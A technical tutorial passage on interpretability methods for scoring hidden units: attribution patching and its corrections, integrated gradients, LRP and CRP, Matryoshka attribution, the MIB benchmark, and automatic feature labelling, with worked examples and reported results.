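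Scoring units this way takes one run for each unit on each prompt. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) needed between 63,000 and 144,000 runs per task, even though its units were whole attention heads and MLP modules. With tens of thousands of SAE latents active on a prompt, the method is impractical.

The scores can also mislead because each is exact only for a change to one unit. Suppose $y = \min(1, h_1 + h_2)$ and both units equal 1. Ablating either unit alone leaves the output at 1, so both score zero, even though ablating both lowers the output to 0. Single ablations underestimate the effect of two units whenever either can compensate for the loss of the other.

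### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every unit from one gradient calculation:

$$\hat{R}_k = (h_k - h'_k)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_k}$$

This method is gradient times input, with hidden units in place of pixels and the second prompt's activations as the baseline. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many units there are.

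The estimate fails when the output has levelled off. Consider a single unit with $h = 2$ and a baseline of 0, and let the output be $y = \mathrm{sigmoid}(4h)$. The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The true effect of the unit is

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}(8) - \mathrm{sigmoid}(0) = 0.9997 - 0.5 = 0.4997$$

The gradient at $h = 2$ is $4y(1-y) \approx 0.00134$, so attribution patching gives

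$$2 \times 0.00134 \approx 0.0027$$

which is less than a hundredth of the true effect. The unit has already pushed the output almost to its maximum. A small change in the unit therefore does almost nothing, although removing the unit would halve the output. This failure is called saturation. Taking the gradient at the baseline doesn't help, because the slope there is 1 and the estimate becomes 2, four times too large.

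Using the gradient at the actual input can also overestimate a unit's effect. If $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h - 1)$ and $h = 1.1$, the unit has just crossed the threshold and its true effect is 0.1. But the gradient is 1, so attribution patching gives 1.1.

In a transformer, saturation often occurs in the attention modules. The softmax, which turns raw attention scores into weights that sum to 1, flattens out when one position receives nearly all the weight. *AtP* (2024) identifies this as one of two reasons why attribution patching misses important units. It recomputes the softmax exactly for each changed unit and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. The other reason is cancellation. When a unit's large positive and negative effects nearly offset each other, a modest error in either can hide the unit. Randomly dropping parts of the backward pass prevents these effects from cancelling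 every time.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the curvature of the network after the unit, and not to the unit's own activation function. The two curvatures differed by factors of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated. Zhang and Wang therefore add the next term of the Taylor series, where $H_{kk}$ is the second derivative of the output with respect to the unit:

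$$\hat{R}_k = (h_k - h'_k)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_k} - \tfrac{1}{2}(h_k - h'_k)^2 H_{kk}$$

Zhang and Wang recommend suspicion when the size of the new term divided by the size of the old estimate reaches 0.3. In the sigmoid example this ratio is about 4, but the corrected estimate is still only 0.013. A single correction cannot fix the estimate under deep saturation, because the curve is nearly flat around $h = 2$ and its derivatives there contain little information about the steep part. Splitting the change into several steps and correcting the estimate for each step works better.

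They measured the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, which researchers call indirect object identification:

| Model | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
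| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

On Pythia-410M the single correction overshot and doubled the error. On factual recall, every method they tried left errors above 30%.

Such errors can change which units an analyst finds. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th. The correction needs separate backward passes for each unit, whereas an exact patch needs one forward pass, so an analyst who doubts a particular unit's score may as well patch that unit.

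*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses a limited number of exact patches to improve the estimates for unpatched units as well. On a single prompt, the errors of many units have the same sign. The method patches a representative sample of units, takes the median error and adds it to the estimate for every unpatched unit. It uses the remaining exact patches on the units with the largest estimates. With 256 patches per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time to patch only the units with the largest estimates.

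Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. On factual completion, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in the units' average effects by 75% to 79%, without any patching on the new prompts. Learning the corrections takes computation up front, so the method saves computation overall only after a few thousand prompts.

### Integrating along a path

Integrated gradients, described in the first section, avoids saturation. It can score hidden units by integrating gradients along a straight line from the layer's baseline activations to its actual ones, instead of from one input to another.

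In the sigmoid example, five evenly spaced points along the path have these gradients:

| $h$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.856 | 0.305 | 0.071 | 0.015 | 0.003 |

Their average is 0.2498. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 0.4996, almost exactly the true effect. Nearly all of it comes from the first two points, where the output is still rising.

When there are few points, their placement matters. The table uses the middle of each step, but many implementations use the end, which here gives 0.30 with five steps and 0.40 with ten.

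Integrated gradients also handles redundancy better than single ablations, because it changes all the units in the layer together. In the example $y = \min(1, h_1 + h_2)$, the output rises over the first half of the path and then stays flat, so each unit scores ½. These scores add up to the output of 1, whereas single ablations gave each unit a score of zero.

Integrating over activations requires a separate path for every layer. Conductance, from the first section, moves the input instead and follows what happens in all the layers at once. Its original formula multiplies derivatives for every pair of an input feature and a hidden unit, and Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their implementation scaled poorly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that an analyst who only wants the total for each unit can skip the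 pairs. By the chain rule, adding up the effects of all the input features on $h_k$ gives the rate at which $h_k$ changes along the path:

$$\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_i} = \frac{dh_k}{d\alpha}$$

The total conductance of the unit is therefore

$$R_k = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{dh_k}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, the analyst runs the network at several points along the path. At each point, they multiply the unit's change since the previous point by the current gradient. They then add up the products.

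Some software uses a shortcut that multiplies the unit's overall change by its average gradient. The result differs from that of the original method when the unit does not change steadily. A unit that rises and then returns to its starting value scores zero with the shortcut, even if it raised the output on the way up and had no effect on the way down. Arora and colleagues call the shortcut mathematically incorrect but found that it gave very similar results to the original method on language models.

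Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 filters (also called channels). Ablating filters in order of their conductance changed the predicted class after 3.7 filters on average. Across 100 photographs, conductance correlated at 0.79 with the effects of single ablations, while gradient times activation correlated at 0.92. They warn that this comparison favours gradients, since ablating one filter at a time is much like measuring a slope.

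Conductance did better in a second test, which trained small classifiers on only each method's highest-scoring filters. With five filters, accuracy averaged 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient times activation. This test shows that the filters carry information about the class, but an ablation would give stronger evidence that the network uses them.

### LRP rules for transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one backward pass, like attribution patching, but replaces the gradient with a coefficient that is less sensitive to local slopes. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, write the score as

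$$\hat{R}_k = (h_k - h'_k)\,\rho_k$$

where $\rho_k$ is the coefficient that LRP computes for the unit. Most of their rules treat part of a nonlinear step as a constant, so that the step becomes linear:

| Step in the transformer | Calculation | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation | Hold the standard deviation constant |
| Activation function (SiLU) | $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ | Hold $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ constant |
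| Gate | $a \cdot b$ | Give half the score to each factor |
| Attention | Add up values $v_j$ with weights $A_j$ | Hold the weights constant |

The SiLU activation function shows why this can help. It reaches its minimum at $x \approx -1.28$, where its output is −0.28 and its gradient is zero, so gradient times activation gives the unit a score of zero. The LRP rule treats the sigmoid factor as a constant, 0.218, and gives the unit a score of $-1.28 \times 0.218 = -0.28$, its whole output.

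The gate rule prevents double counting. If $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the product is 6. Gradient times input gives 6 to each factor and 12 in total, while the LRP rule gives 3 to each.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the names task. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for their method. The improvement was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

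The attention rule is the most questionable because it holds the attention weights constant. These weights determine how much an attention head copies from each position, and the values are what it copies. With the weights held constant, the whole score goes to the values, so units that affect only the weights get no credit through that head. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) contrasts this rule with AttnLRP, a set of rules that divides the score between weights and values and then passes the weights' share back through the softmax.

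Both versions are easy to run. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that AttnLRP amounts to gradient times input after some changes to the nonlinear layers. Computing an ordinary heatmap therefore also gives a score for every hidden unit, which is the unit's activation times the modified gradient. *Latent Feature Attribution*, the guide to the AttnLRP software library LXT, demonstrates this on Llama 3.1 8B with the prompt "I have 5 cats and 3 dogs. My cats love to play with my", for which the model predicts "dogs". In the early layers, the positions of "cats" and "dogs" have clear scores, but in later layers almost all the relevance is at the last position.

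Attribution patching estimates the result of a patch, whereas LRP scores do not estimate a single well-defined quantity. The LRP rules hold constant some factors that would change if someone changed the unit. How well the scores predict the effects of interventions therefore depends on the rules and has to be tested.

### Learning a mask

The estimators so far score units separately or along one fixed path. A training algorithm can instead learn a mask that keeps some units and replaces the others, adjusting the choice until the output is preserved. Earlier versions add a penalty for keeping too many units. The strength of the penalty determines how many remain, so comparing sets of different sizes requires training many masks.

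Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues introduced in September 2026, trains for all sizes at once. Each unit has a score $s_k$, initially zero. Every training step uses a pair of prompts with different answers:

1. Draw a random budget $B$, the number of units to keep, between one and all but one.
2. Turn the scores into a soft mask, with a value between 0 and 1 for every unit and a total of $B$.
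3. Run the network on the first prompt, but mix each unit's activation with its activation on the second prompt. The lower the unit's mask value, the more of the second activation it receives.
4. Measure how strongly the output still favours the first prompt's answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent to strengthen that preference.

The mask in step 2 is

$$\alpha_k = \mathrm{sigmoid}(s_k + c), \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k = B$$

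where the algorithm chooses $c$ to make the total correct. With three units that score 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives mask values of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. The mixture in step 3 is

$$h^*_k = \alpha_k h_k + (1 - \alpha_k)\, h'_k$$

where $h_k$ is the value the unit computes during this run, after any changes to earlier layers.

Raising the budget raises every unit's mask value without changing the order of the units, so the best ten units are always among the best twenty, like the nested Russian dolls that give the method its name. The soft mask also lets gradients reach every score, whereas a hard choice between keeping and replacing each unit would block them.

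Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the method's expected scores are proportional to a weighted version of integrated gradients, measured relative to the average unit. This relationship no longer holds in later steps because the mask differs between units. The algorithm then tests each unit while lower-ranked units are mostly replaced, so the scores can reflect how units interact.

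The scores rank hidden units for a whole task rather than dividing one output among them. Adding 10 to every score would leave the masks unchanged, so a score of 4 does not mean twice the contribution of a score of 2. The scores are neither complete nor linear, so the impossibility theorem from the second section does not apply to them.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare such methods on the same tasks. Its main track uses four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are the names task, two-digit arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice questions. Each method ranks either a model's nodes, such as attention heads and MLP modules, or the edges that connect them. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked nodes or edges, which form a circuit, and patches everything else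 with activations from a second prompt.

Let $m$ be the difference between the scores of the first prompt's answer and the second prompt's answer. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is the share of the full model's preference that it recovers:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the model with every part patched. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model, and summarises the curve in two ways:

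- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Zero is best.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the parts that help a model do a task well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including what makes the right answer less likely.

Exact patching, which patches edges one at a time, gave the best CMD for GPT-2 on the names task (0.02). But on Qwen-2.5 it gave 0.49, while versions of integrated gradients gave 0.01 and 0.02. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it was slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many.

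Matryoshka attribution leads the benchmark's public ranking for circuits. Its edge-level version averaged a CPR of 5.6 on a secret test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favoured the right answer 5.6 times as strongly as the full model did. They can exceed the full model because they omit parts that favour the other answer. The method is very good at finding the parts that favour an answer, but the circuits that earned this score do not reproduce the model's behaviour. Their CPR implies a CMD of at least 4.6, worse than the roughly 0.7 that random circuits score. Explaining how strongly the model actually favours an answer would require a different training objective.

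Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for two reasons. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can offset poor ones at others. The area under the curve also depends mostly on large circuits, because half of the curve's width lies between circuits with 50% and 100% of the model. Only a tenth lies below 10%, where a circuit is small enough to be a useful explanation. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, only because the largest circuit is the whole model.

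The proposed compactness measure records how often a circuit scores the right answer above the alternative, by any margin, and gives small circuits much more weight. On compactness, Matryoshka attribution was either the best method or close behind integrated gradients, depending on the units. Drawing small budgets more often during training put Matryoshka attribution ahead of integrated gradients but lowered its CPR.

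The differences between estimators are smaller for nodes than for edges. These are average CPR scores over twelve combinations of model and task, on the validation data:

| Estimator | CPR | Passes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 100–1,000 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 100–1,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 500–5,000 |
| Patching one node at a time | 1.15 | 63,000–144,000 |
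| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 1,000–10,000 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 100–1,000 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 500 |

Going from five to ten steps improved integrated gradients considerably, but thirty steps did no better than ten. AttnLRP matched integrated gradients with a tenth of the computation. RelP did much worse, despite its high correlation with exact patching in GPT-2 Large. That correlation was measured across MLP outputs alone, whereas the benchmark ranks attention heads and MLP modules together. Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient methods differ from Matryoshka attribution mainly on the MLP modules.

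A second track of the benchmark tests whether patching selected units changes one variable in the model's reasoning, such as the position of the correct answer in a list. Directions trained for this purpose worked best, and SAE latents did no better than ordinary neurons.

### Why an active unit need not cause the behaviour

Many analysts look for relevant units by recording activations on many prompts and picking the units that are most active when a behaviour occurs. This method is purely observational, so it can pick units that have no effect on the output.

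Suppose two hidden units always have the same activation, but the output depends only on the second, with $y = h_2$. Both units predict the output perfectly, but ablating the first does not change it. Recordings of ordinary activity cannot reveal this difference between the units because their activations are always equal.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found a case in Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical measure of association ranked one SAE latent first and another 23rd. Ablating the first barely changed the probability, although it altered the activations four times as much as ablating the 23rd, which raised the probability to 0.403. They selected this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but does not show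 how common it is.

Statistics that use only activations and outputs from natural prompts cannot determine the size of the effect of an ablation or a steering vector, or even its sign. Natural prompts only show how the output varies across combinations of activations that occur together, while an ablation or a steering vector usually pushes the activations in a direction outside those combinations. Two networks can agree on every observed prompt, and therefore have the same statistics, but still respond in opposite ways to that push.

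The result depends on how varied the prompts are. Guo and colleagues worked with groups of at most eleven similar prompts, which can reveal at most ten directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. In their data, almost all of a typical steering change lay outside the observed directions. A larger and more varied collection of prompts would cover more of the space, but anyone with access to the network can instead compute the gradient, which measures the output's response in every direction.

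They compare gradients with a linear probe, which fits a straight line to the relation between a latent's activation and the output. The difference between the probe's prediction and the first-order effect of an intervention has exactly three sources:

- **Curvature.** The probe fits a slope across prompts, while the gradient measures the slope at each prompt. With the sigmoid from earlier and two prompts at $h = 0$ and $h = 2$, the fitted slope is 0.25 and the average gradient is 0.50.
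- **Other activations.** The latent's activation rises and falls together with others, but the intervention changes only the latent. In the example $y = h_2$, a probe on $h_1$ predicts an effect of 1 and the true effect is 0. A probe that reads only the last position in the text also misses any effect of the latent at earlier positions.
- **Ablations of varying size.** Ablating a latent changes more on prompts where it is strongly active, and the output may be more sensitive on those same prompts. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on half of the prompts, with a gradient of 2, and is zero on the rest, with a gradient of 0. Multiplying the averages predicts a drop of 0.5, but the average drop is 1.

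Guo and colleagues compared the effects implied by a probe with gradient-based effects in four language models, using one sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each. For latents that the association measure selected, the gradient-based effect was typically only 3% to 5% as large as the probe implied. The effects of small steering interventions matched the gradient-based effects almost exactly.

The gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect of ablating a single latent in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe scored below 50%, the rate expected from random guessing, partly because it often predicted zero for latents that were inactive at the last position, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong. The gradient also predicted the size of the effect better, with an average error lower than the probe's by 0.11 to 0.30 standard deviations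 of the answer's log-probability.

Gradients give only a first-order estimate. When the steering strength reached five times a latent's highest observed activation, the predicted effect per unit of steering was usually off by more than half the size of the actual effect. Associations are a reasonable way to find candidates, but supporting a claim about what an intervention will do requires computing a gradient or, for large changes, running the intervention.

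### Matching the estimator to the question

| Question | Budget | Estimator | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if we change these few units? | One run per change | Ablation or patching, of single units and of the whole set | Redundant units hide each other's effects |
| Which of thousands of units are worth testing? | One backward pass per prompt | Attribution patching or AttnLRP | Saturation or cancellation hides important units |
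| How large is each unit's own effect, when there are too many to patch? | One backward pass and a few hundred patches | Attribution patching with corrections from exact patches | The sampled errors may not represent the rest |
| How much of this output came from each unit in the layer? | Ten or more passes per prompt | Integrated gradients or conductance | The scores depend on the baseline |
| Which small set of units is enough for a task? | Hundreds to thousands of training steps | Matryoshka attribution | The circuit may exceed the model instead of reproducing it |
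| Which units are active when a behaviour occurs? | Recorded activations only | Correlations or probes | The units may have no effect |

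## Showing where a hidden unit acts and what it stands for

Scoring the hidden units of an image classifier produces a ranked list of channel numbers. The scores don't show which part of the image each channel responded to or what the channel detects in general, so an analyst has to find out both to make sense of the list.

### A heatmap for each unit

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) produces a separate heatmap for each hidden unit. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, built it on LRP, in which each unit divides its share of the output score, called its relevance, among the units that feed it. CRP adds a condition: at a chosen layer, only selected units pass their relevance on. The LRP rule becomes

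$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_j a_j w_{jk}}\, \delta_k R_k$$

where $\delta_k$ is 1 for the selected units and 0 for all others. Layers without a condition follow the ordinary rule.

In the three-pixel network from the first section, neuron A has a relevance of 6 and neuron B has −1. Selecting only A gives the pixels scores of 2, 4 and 0, while selecting only B gives 0, −2 and 1. These are the two columns of the joint explanation, and selecting both neurons gives the ordinary heatmap of 2, 2 and 1. CRP therefore carries out the second step of two-step attribution, usually with whole channels as the hidden units. An analyst can also set conditions at several layers, so that only relevance passing through a selected unit at each of those layers reaches the pixels.

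If the LRP rules conserve relevance, the values in each unit's heatmap add up to that unit's score. These totals help prevent a common misreading of ordinary heatmaps, which is to assume that the feature that stands out most contributed most. In one photograph of a dog, a "fur" channel contributed more to the prediction than an "eye" channel, but the eye still stood out in the ordinary heatmap because its smaller total was concentrated on far fewer pixels.

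Achtibat and colleagues use a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, to show what the separate heatmaps add. The ordinary heatmap highlights the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It does not show whether the classifier used their colour or their shape, or how much they mattered compared with the feathers. Ordinary heatmaps for other species also almost always highlight the head or upper body.

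CRP produces a heatmap and a set of example images for each of the five most relevant channels in one layer. The researchers named the channels from the examples. "Red spot" and "black eyes" act on the head, two "dots" channels act on the torso, and a channel for elongated dots and stripes acts on the wings. The dotted texture contributed most to the prediction, which the ordinary heatmap did not show. The researchers also added up each channel's relevance within small regions of the photograph and found that "red spot" was the second most relevant channel at the tail, which has a red stripe.

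The method does not always give a readable result. For a photograph of a koala, four of the five most relevant channels acted on the face, but Achtibat and colleagues could not tell what any of them detected there.

Separate heatmaps are especially useful for networks that outline objects, because an ordinary heatmap of such a prediction often repeats the outline. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) adapts CRP to these networks. The method gives a starting relevance of 1 to each output pixel that the network assigns to the object and 0 to every other pixel. In an image of a horse jumping a hurdle, one relevant channel responded to vertical bars and its heatmap highlighted the hurdle, which showed that the network had used the hurdle as evidence for the horse. Activations alone would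 not have shown this, since the most active channels could just as well have been responding to the rider.

### Four channels that respond to buttons

Two channels can respond to the same part of an image and still have opposite effects on the prediction. In VGG16, Achtibat and colleagues found a group of channels that respond to buttons and keys. They compared four of them on photographs of laptops and remote controls. All four were active in similar places, but their relevance differed:

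| Channel | What its examples show | Effect on "remote control" | Effect on "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons and dials | For | Against |
| 357 | Computer keyboards | Against | For |
| 446 | Keys both round and angular | Almost none | None or slightly against |

Channel 446 matters for a different class, "typewriter keyboard". An analyst who compared only activations might have merged the four channels into one "button" concept and missed what the classifier uses to tell the two devices apart. The comparison uses only a few photographs, so it does not show how often similar channels play different roles.

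### Examples that activate a unit and examples where it matters

To find out what a unit detects, researchers usually run a large collection of images through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. But an active unit doesn't always affect the prediction, so Achtibat and colleagues propose relevance maximization (RelMax), which instead picks the images on which the unit has the highest relevance.

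Activation and relevance can rank inputs differently. Suppose the score is the output of a later unit that computes ReLU(x1 − x2), where x1 and x2 are the activations of two hidden units. When x1 = 5 and x2 = 6, the score is zero, so both units have zero relevance. When x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, the score is 2 and x1 has a relevance of 3. The first input is therefore the better example of x1 by activation, but the second is better by relevance.

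In one channel of a real network, the correlation between the neurons' average activation and average relevance was only 0.11. A channel has one activation for each position in the image, so an analyst must rank images by either the sum or the maximum over positions. For one VGG16 channel, summed activation selected scenes of the sea, as did relevance whether summed or maximum, but maximum activation selected mostly dogs' legs with long fur. Across the network's layers, switching between sum and maximum changed the examples selected by relevance (RelMax) less than those selected by activation.

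RelMax can also select examples for one class at a time. For another channel, the most relevant images showed various objects but suggested that the colour red mattered. Selecting examples for each of the three classes that relied on the channel most (strawberries, ambulances and hens) made this clearer, because the relevant parts were red in all three.

RelMax, like the label-free scores in the third section, gives a unit no credit for keeping later units inactive, so it misses inputs such as the first one, where x2 switches the output off.

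### The watermark filter

In one photograph of a safe, VGG16 uses a watermark across the middle as evidence for "safe". Channel 361 is one of the most relevant channels in that region. The images that activate these channels most suggest the name "white strokes", while the RelMax examples suggest written characters.

Achtibat and colleagues then searched for other classes in which channel 361 was relevant. Photographs of whistles, mops, screws and can openers had similar watermarks, some hard to see with the naked eye, and the classifier used these too. But the channel was also relevant for a puma's whiskers and a spider's web.

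"Watermark" therefore accurately describes what the channel does in the photograph of the safe but is misleading as a name for the whole channel. Deleting the channel to stop the classifier from relying on watermarks would also remove legitimate evidence for pumas and spiders' webs. Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting only the affected classes. "White strokes" covers all of these uses, but an analyst who saw only that name would have no reason to suspect a problem. A useful record of a unit should include both what activates it and which predictions depend on it.

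### A test with users

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether such explanations help non-experts. They trained two versions of VGG16. For the first, only photographs from 30 randomly chosen classes had a thick black border, so the border helped to predict the class. For the second, every photograph had the border, so it carried no information. On the test images, cropping the border lowered the class score by 31.2% on average in the first version and by 0.3% in the second.

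The participants were 125 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each saw seven predictions from each network, with explanations from only one of five methods, and judged whether the border had affected each prediction. One of the methods was Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network.

With CRP, participants recognised 89.1% of the cases in which the border mattered and 72.6% of those in which it did not. The rates were 74.9% and 52.6% with Grad-CAM, and 53.7% and 49.7% with integrated gradients, which is about what guessing would achieve. Participants also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanations, which the researchers converted to percentages:

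| Method | Correct answers | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

CRP's advantage in accuracy was statistically significant against every other method, but participants rated it least clear. They were most confident when using integrated gradients, even though they made the most mistakes with it. The gaps between CRP and Grad-CAM in clarity and between integrated gradients and CRP in confidence are smaller than the margin of error, so the exact order means little. But the ratings did not track accuracy, and asking users only which explanation they preferred would have favoured the less useful ones.

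The study does not show which part of the CRP display helped. Participants saw heatmaps for four channels, RelMax examples and a short text label for each channel. The captioning program MILAN drafted the labels, and the researchers edited them where they thought necessary. A participant could have answered correctly by reading a label that mentioned a border. None of the other displays had labels, and no group saw CRP with ordinary activation examples, so the result is not evidence for RelMax in particular.

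The task was also easier than a real audit because the participants knew what to look for. Finding an unsuspected shortcut may be much harder. Even with this help, CRP users blamed the border in 27% of the cases where it had no effect. A black border may also have put integrated gradients at a disadvantage, because the method gives black pixels a score of zero if its baseline is black.

### Naming a unit by the words it promotes

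In a language model, an analyst can also name a hidden unit by its effect on the output. Multiplying the unit's direction $d$ by the same fixed vectors that turn the final hidden vector into token scores gives a value for every token:

$$w = W_U\, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(d)$$

Here the rows of $W_U$ are the token vectors, and LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step. The tokens with the highest values are the ones the unit promotes most directly. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, call this VocabProj. It takes a single matrix multiplication but leaves out what later layers do with the direction. Their second method, TokenChange, includes the later layers by raising the unit's activation on 32 random prompts and recording which tokens' scores change most.

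One unit shows why both inputs and outputs matter. It activates on texts about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words about war. Together, these suggest that it helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write a label from each kind of evidence, then tested the labels in two ways. In the input test, another model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the unit more on average. In the output test, a judge read three sets of text, each produced while steering with a different unit, and had to pick the set that matched the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

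Labels from activating examples generally did better on the input test, while labels from output words generally did better on the output test. For SAE latents in the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, activating examples scored 49.2% on the output test, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange, which both use output words. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. *FADE* (2025) found the same trade-off using different measures.

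The researchers also compared two labels for each of 100 latents, one from activating examples and one from VocabProj. The labels were similar for 41 latents. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the output words expressed a broader idea. The labels for the remaining 13 had no clear relation. One of these latents responded to mentions of notable places and organisations but promoted words about self-reflection and purpose. The comparison included only labels that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among latents in general.

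Activating examples also depend on the texts in the collection. Some latents look "dead" because none of those texts activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used prompts built from the output words to activate 62% of the supposedly dead latents they tested in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLP layers. However, output words cannot describe a unit that tracks something without a natural word for it, such as a token's position in the text.

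A label based on the examples that most activate a latent can be a very poor guide to steering. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines a latent in the small chat model Qwen3-1.7B whose top examples were statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", which made "AI self-disclaimer" the natural label. If that label described the latent's effect, suppressing the latent should reduce such disclaimers and amplifying it should not. Strong steering in either direction reduced them. With the latent amplified, the model responded to a question about whether it was sentient with a passage about being deep in contemplation. Steering this strong may push the model far outside its normal operation, so the result rules out the label as a guide to steering but does not show what the latent does at ordinary strengths.

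### Explaining a word by its neighbours

For text classifiers, a highlighted word can be as ambiguous as a highlighted patch of an image. "Trump" can be a verb, a family name or part of the name of a building, and a heatmap over words does not show which of these the classifier used. Yu, Durrani and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, explain a word by showing other words that have similar hidden vectors. Their method, LACOAT, has four steps:

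1. Collect the hidden vectors of words in the training texts and group them into several hundred clusters. Each cluster is a "latent concept".
2. For a new sentence, compute integrated gradients and keep the highest-scoring tokens that together make up half of the total attribution.
3. Use a simple classifier to assign each of these tokens' hidden vectors to a cluster.
4. Ask ChatGPT to describe what the cluster has in common with the sentence, without telling it the prediction.

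In a sentence that a classifier labelled negative, the most important word was "worst". In the first layer, its cluster contained both positive and negative comparatives and superlatives. By the middle layer, the cluster contained mostly negative adjectives and adverbs. In the last layer, the most important token was a special one that represents the whole sentence, and its cluster consisted of similar sentences.

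Annotators judged 50 explanations from the last layer. The cluster helped them understand the prediction in 44 cases and never hindered them. They judged ChatGPT's description accurate in 22 cases and helpful in only 17. It helped with only one of the classifier's 22 incorrect predictions.

The 44 cases are weaker evidence than they appear. The annotators judged whether an explanation helped but did not have to use it in a task, and in the CRP study such impressions did not reliably predict performance. Clusters from the last layer may also mostly repeat the prediction. For the sentiment task, the most important token's vector fell in a cluster dominated by the predicted class more than 99% of the time. Earlier layers are less likely to repeat the prediction, but the annotators did not evaluate them. The attribution step also scores tokens, not clusters, so LACOAT does not measure how much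 a concept contributed.

### How far to trust automatic labels

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of latents, so language models now write most of the labels. One model reads texts that activate a latent and proposes a label. A second model uses the label to predict which new texts will activate the latent. The label's score is the share of correct predictions or a similar measure. Some prompts combine several kinds of evidence. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a prompt that makes activating texts the main evidence and allows promoted words only if they form a clear pattern.

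Good labels help people predict activations. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), annotators read a label and chose which of two texts with similar meanings activated the latent. With labels from the best method, they chose correctly for an average of 43.67 of 50 latents, compared with 25 expected from guessing. The judging models also seem adequate, since GPT-5-mini's judgments matched those of humans 97.3% of the time in *C²R* (2026).

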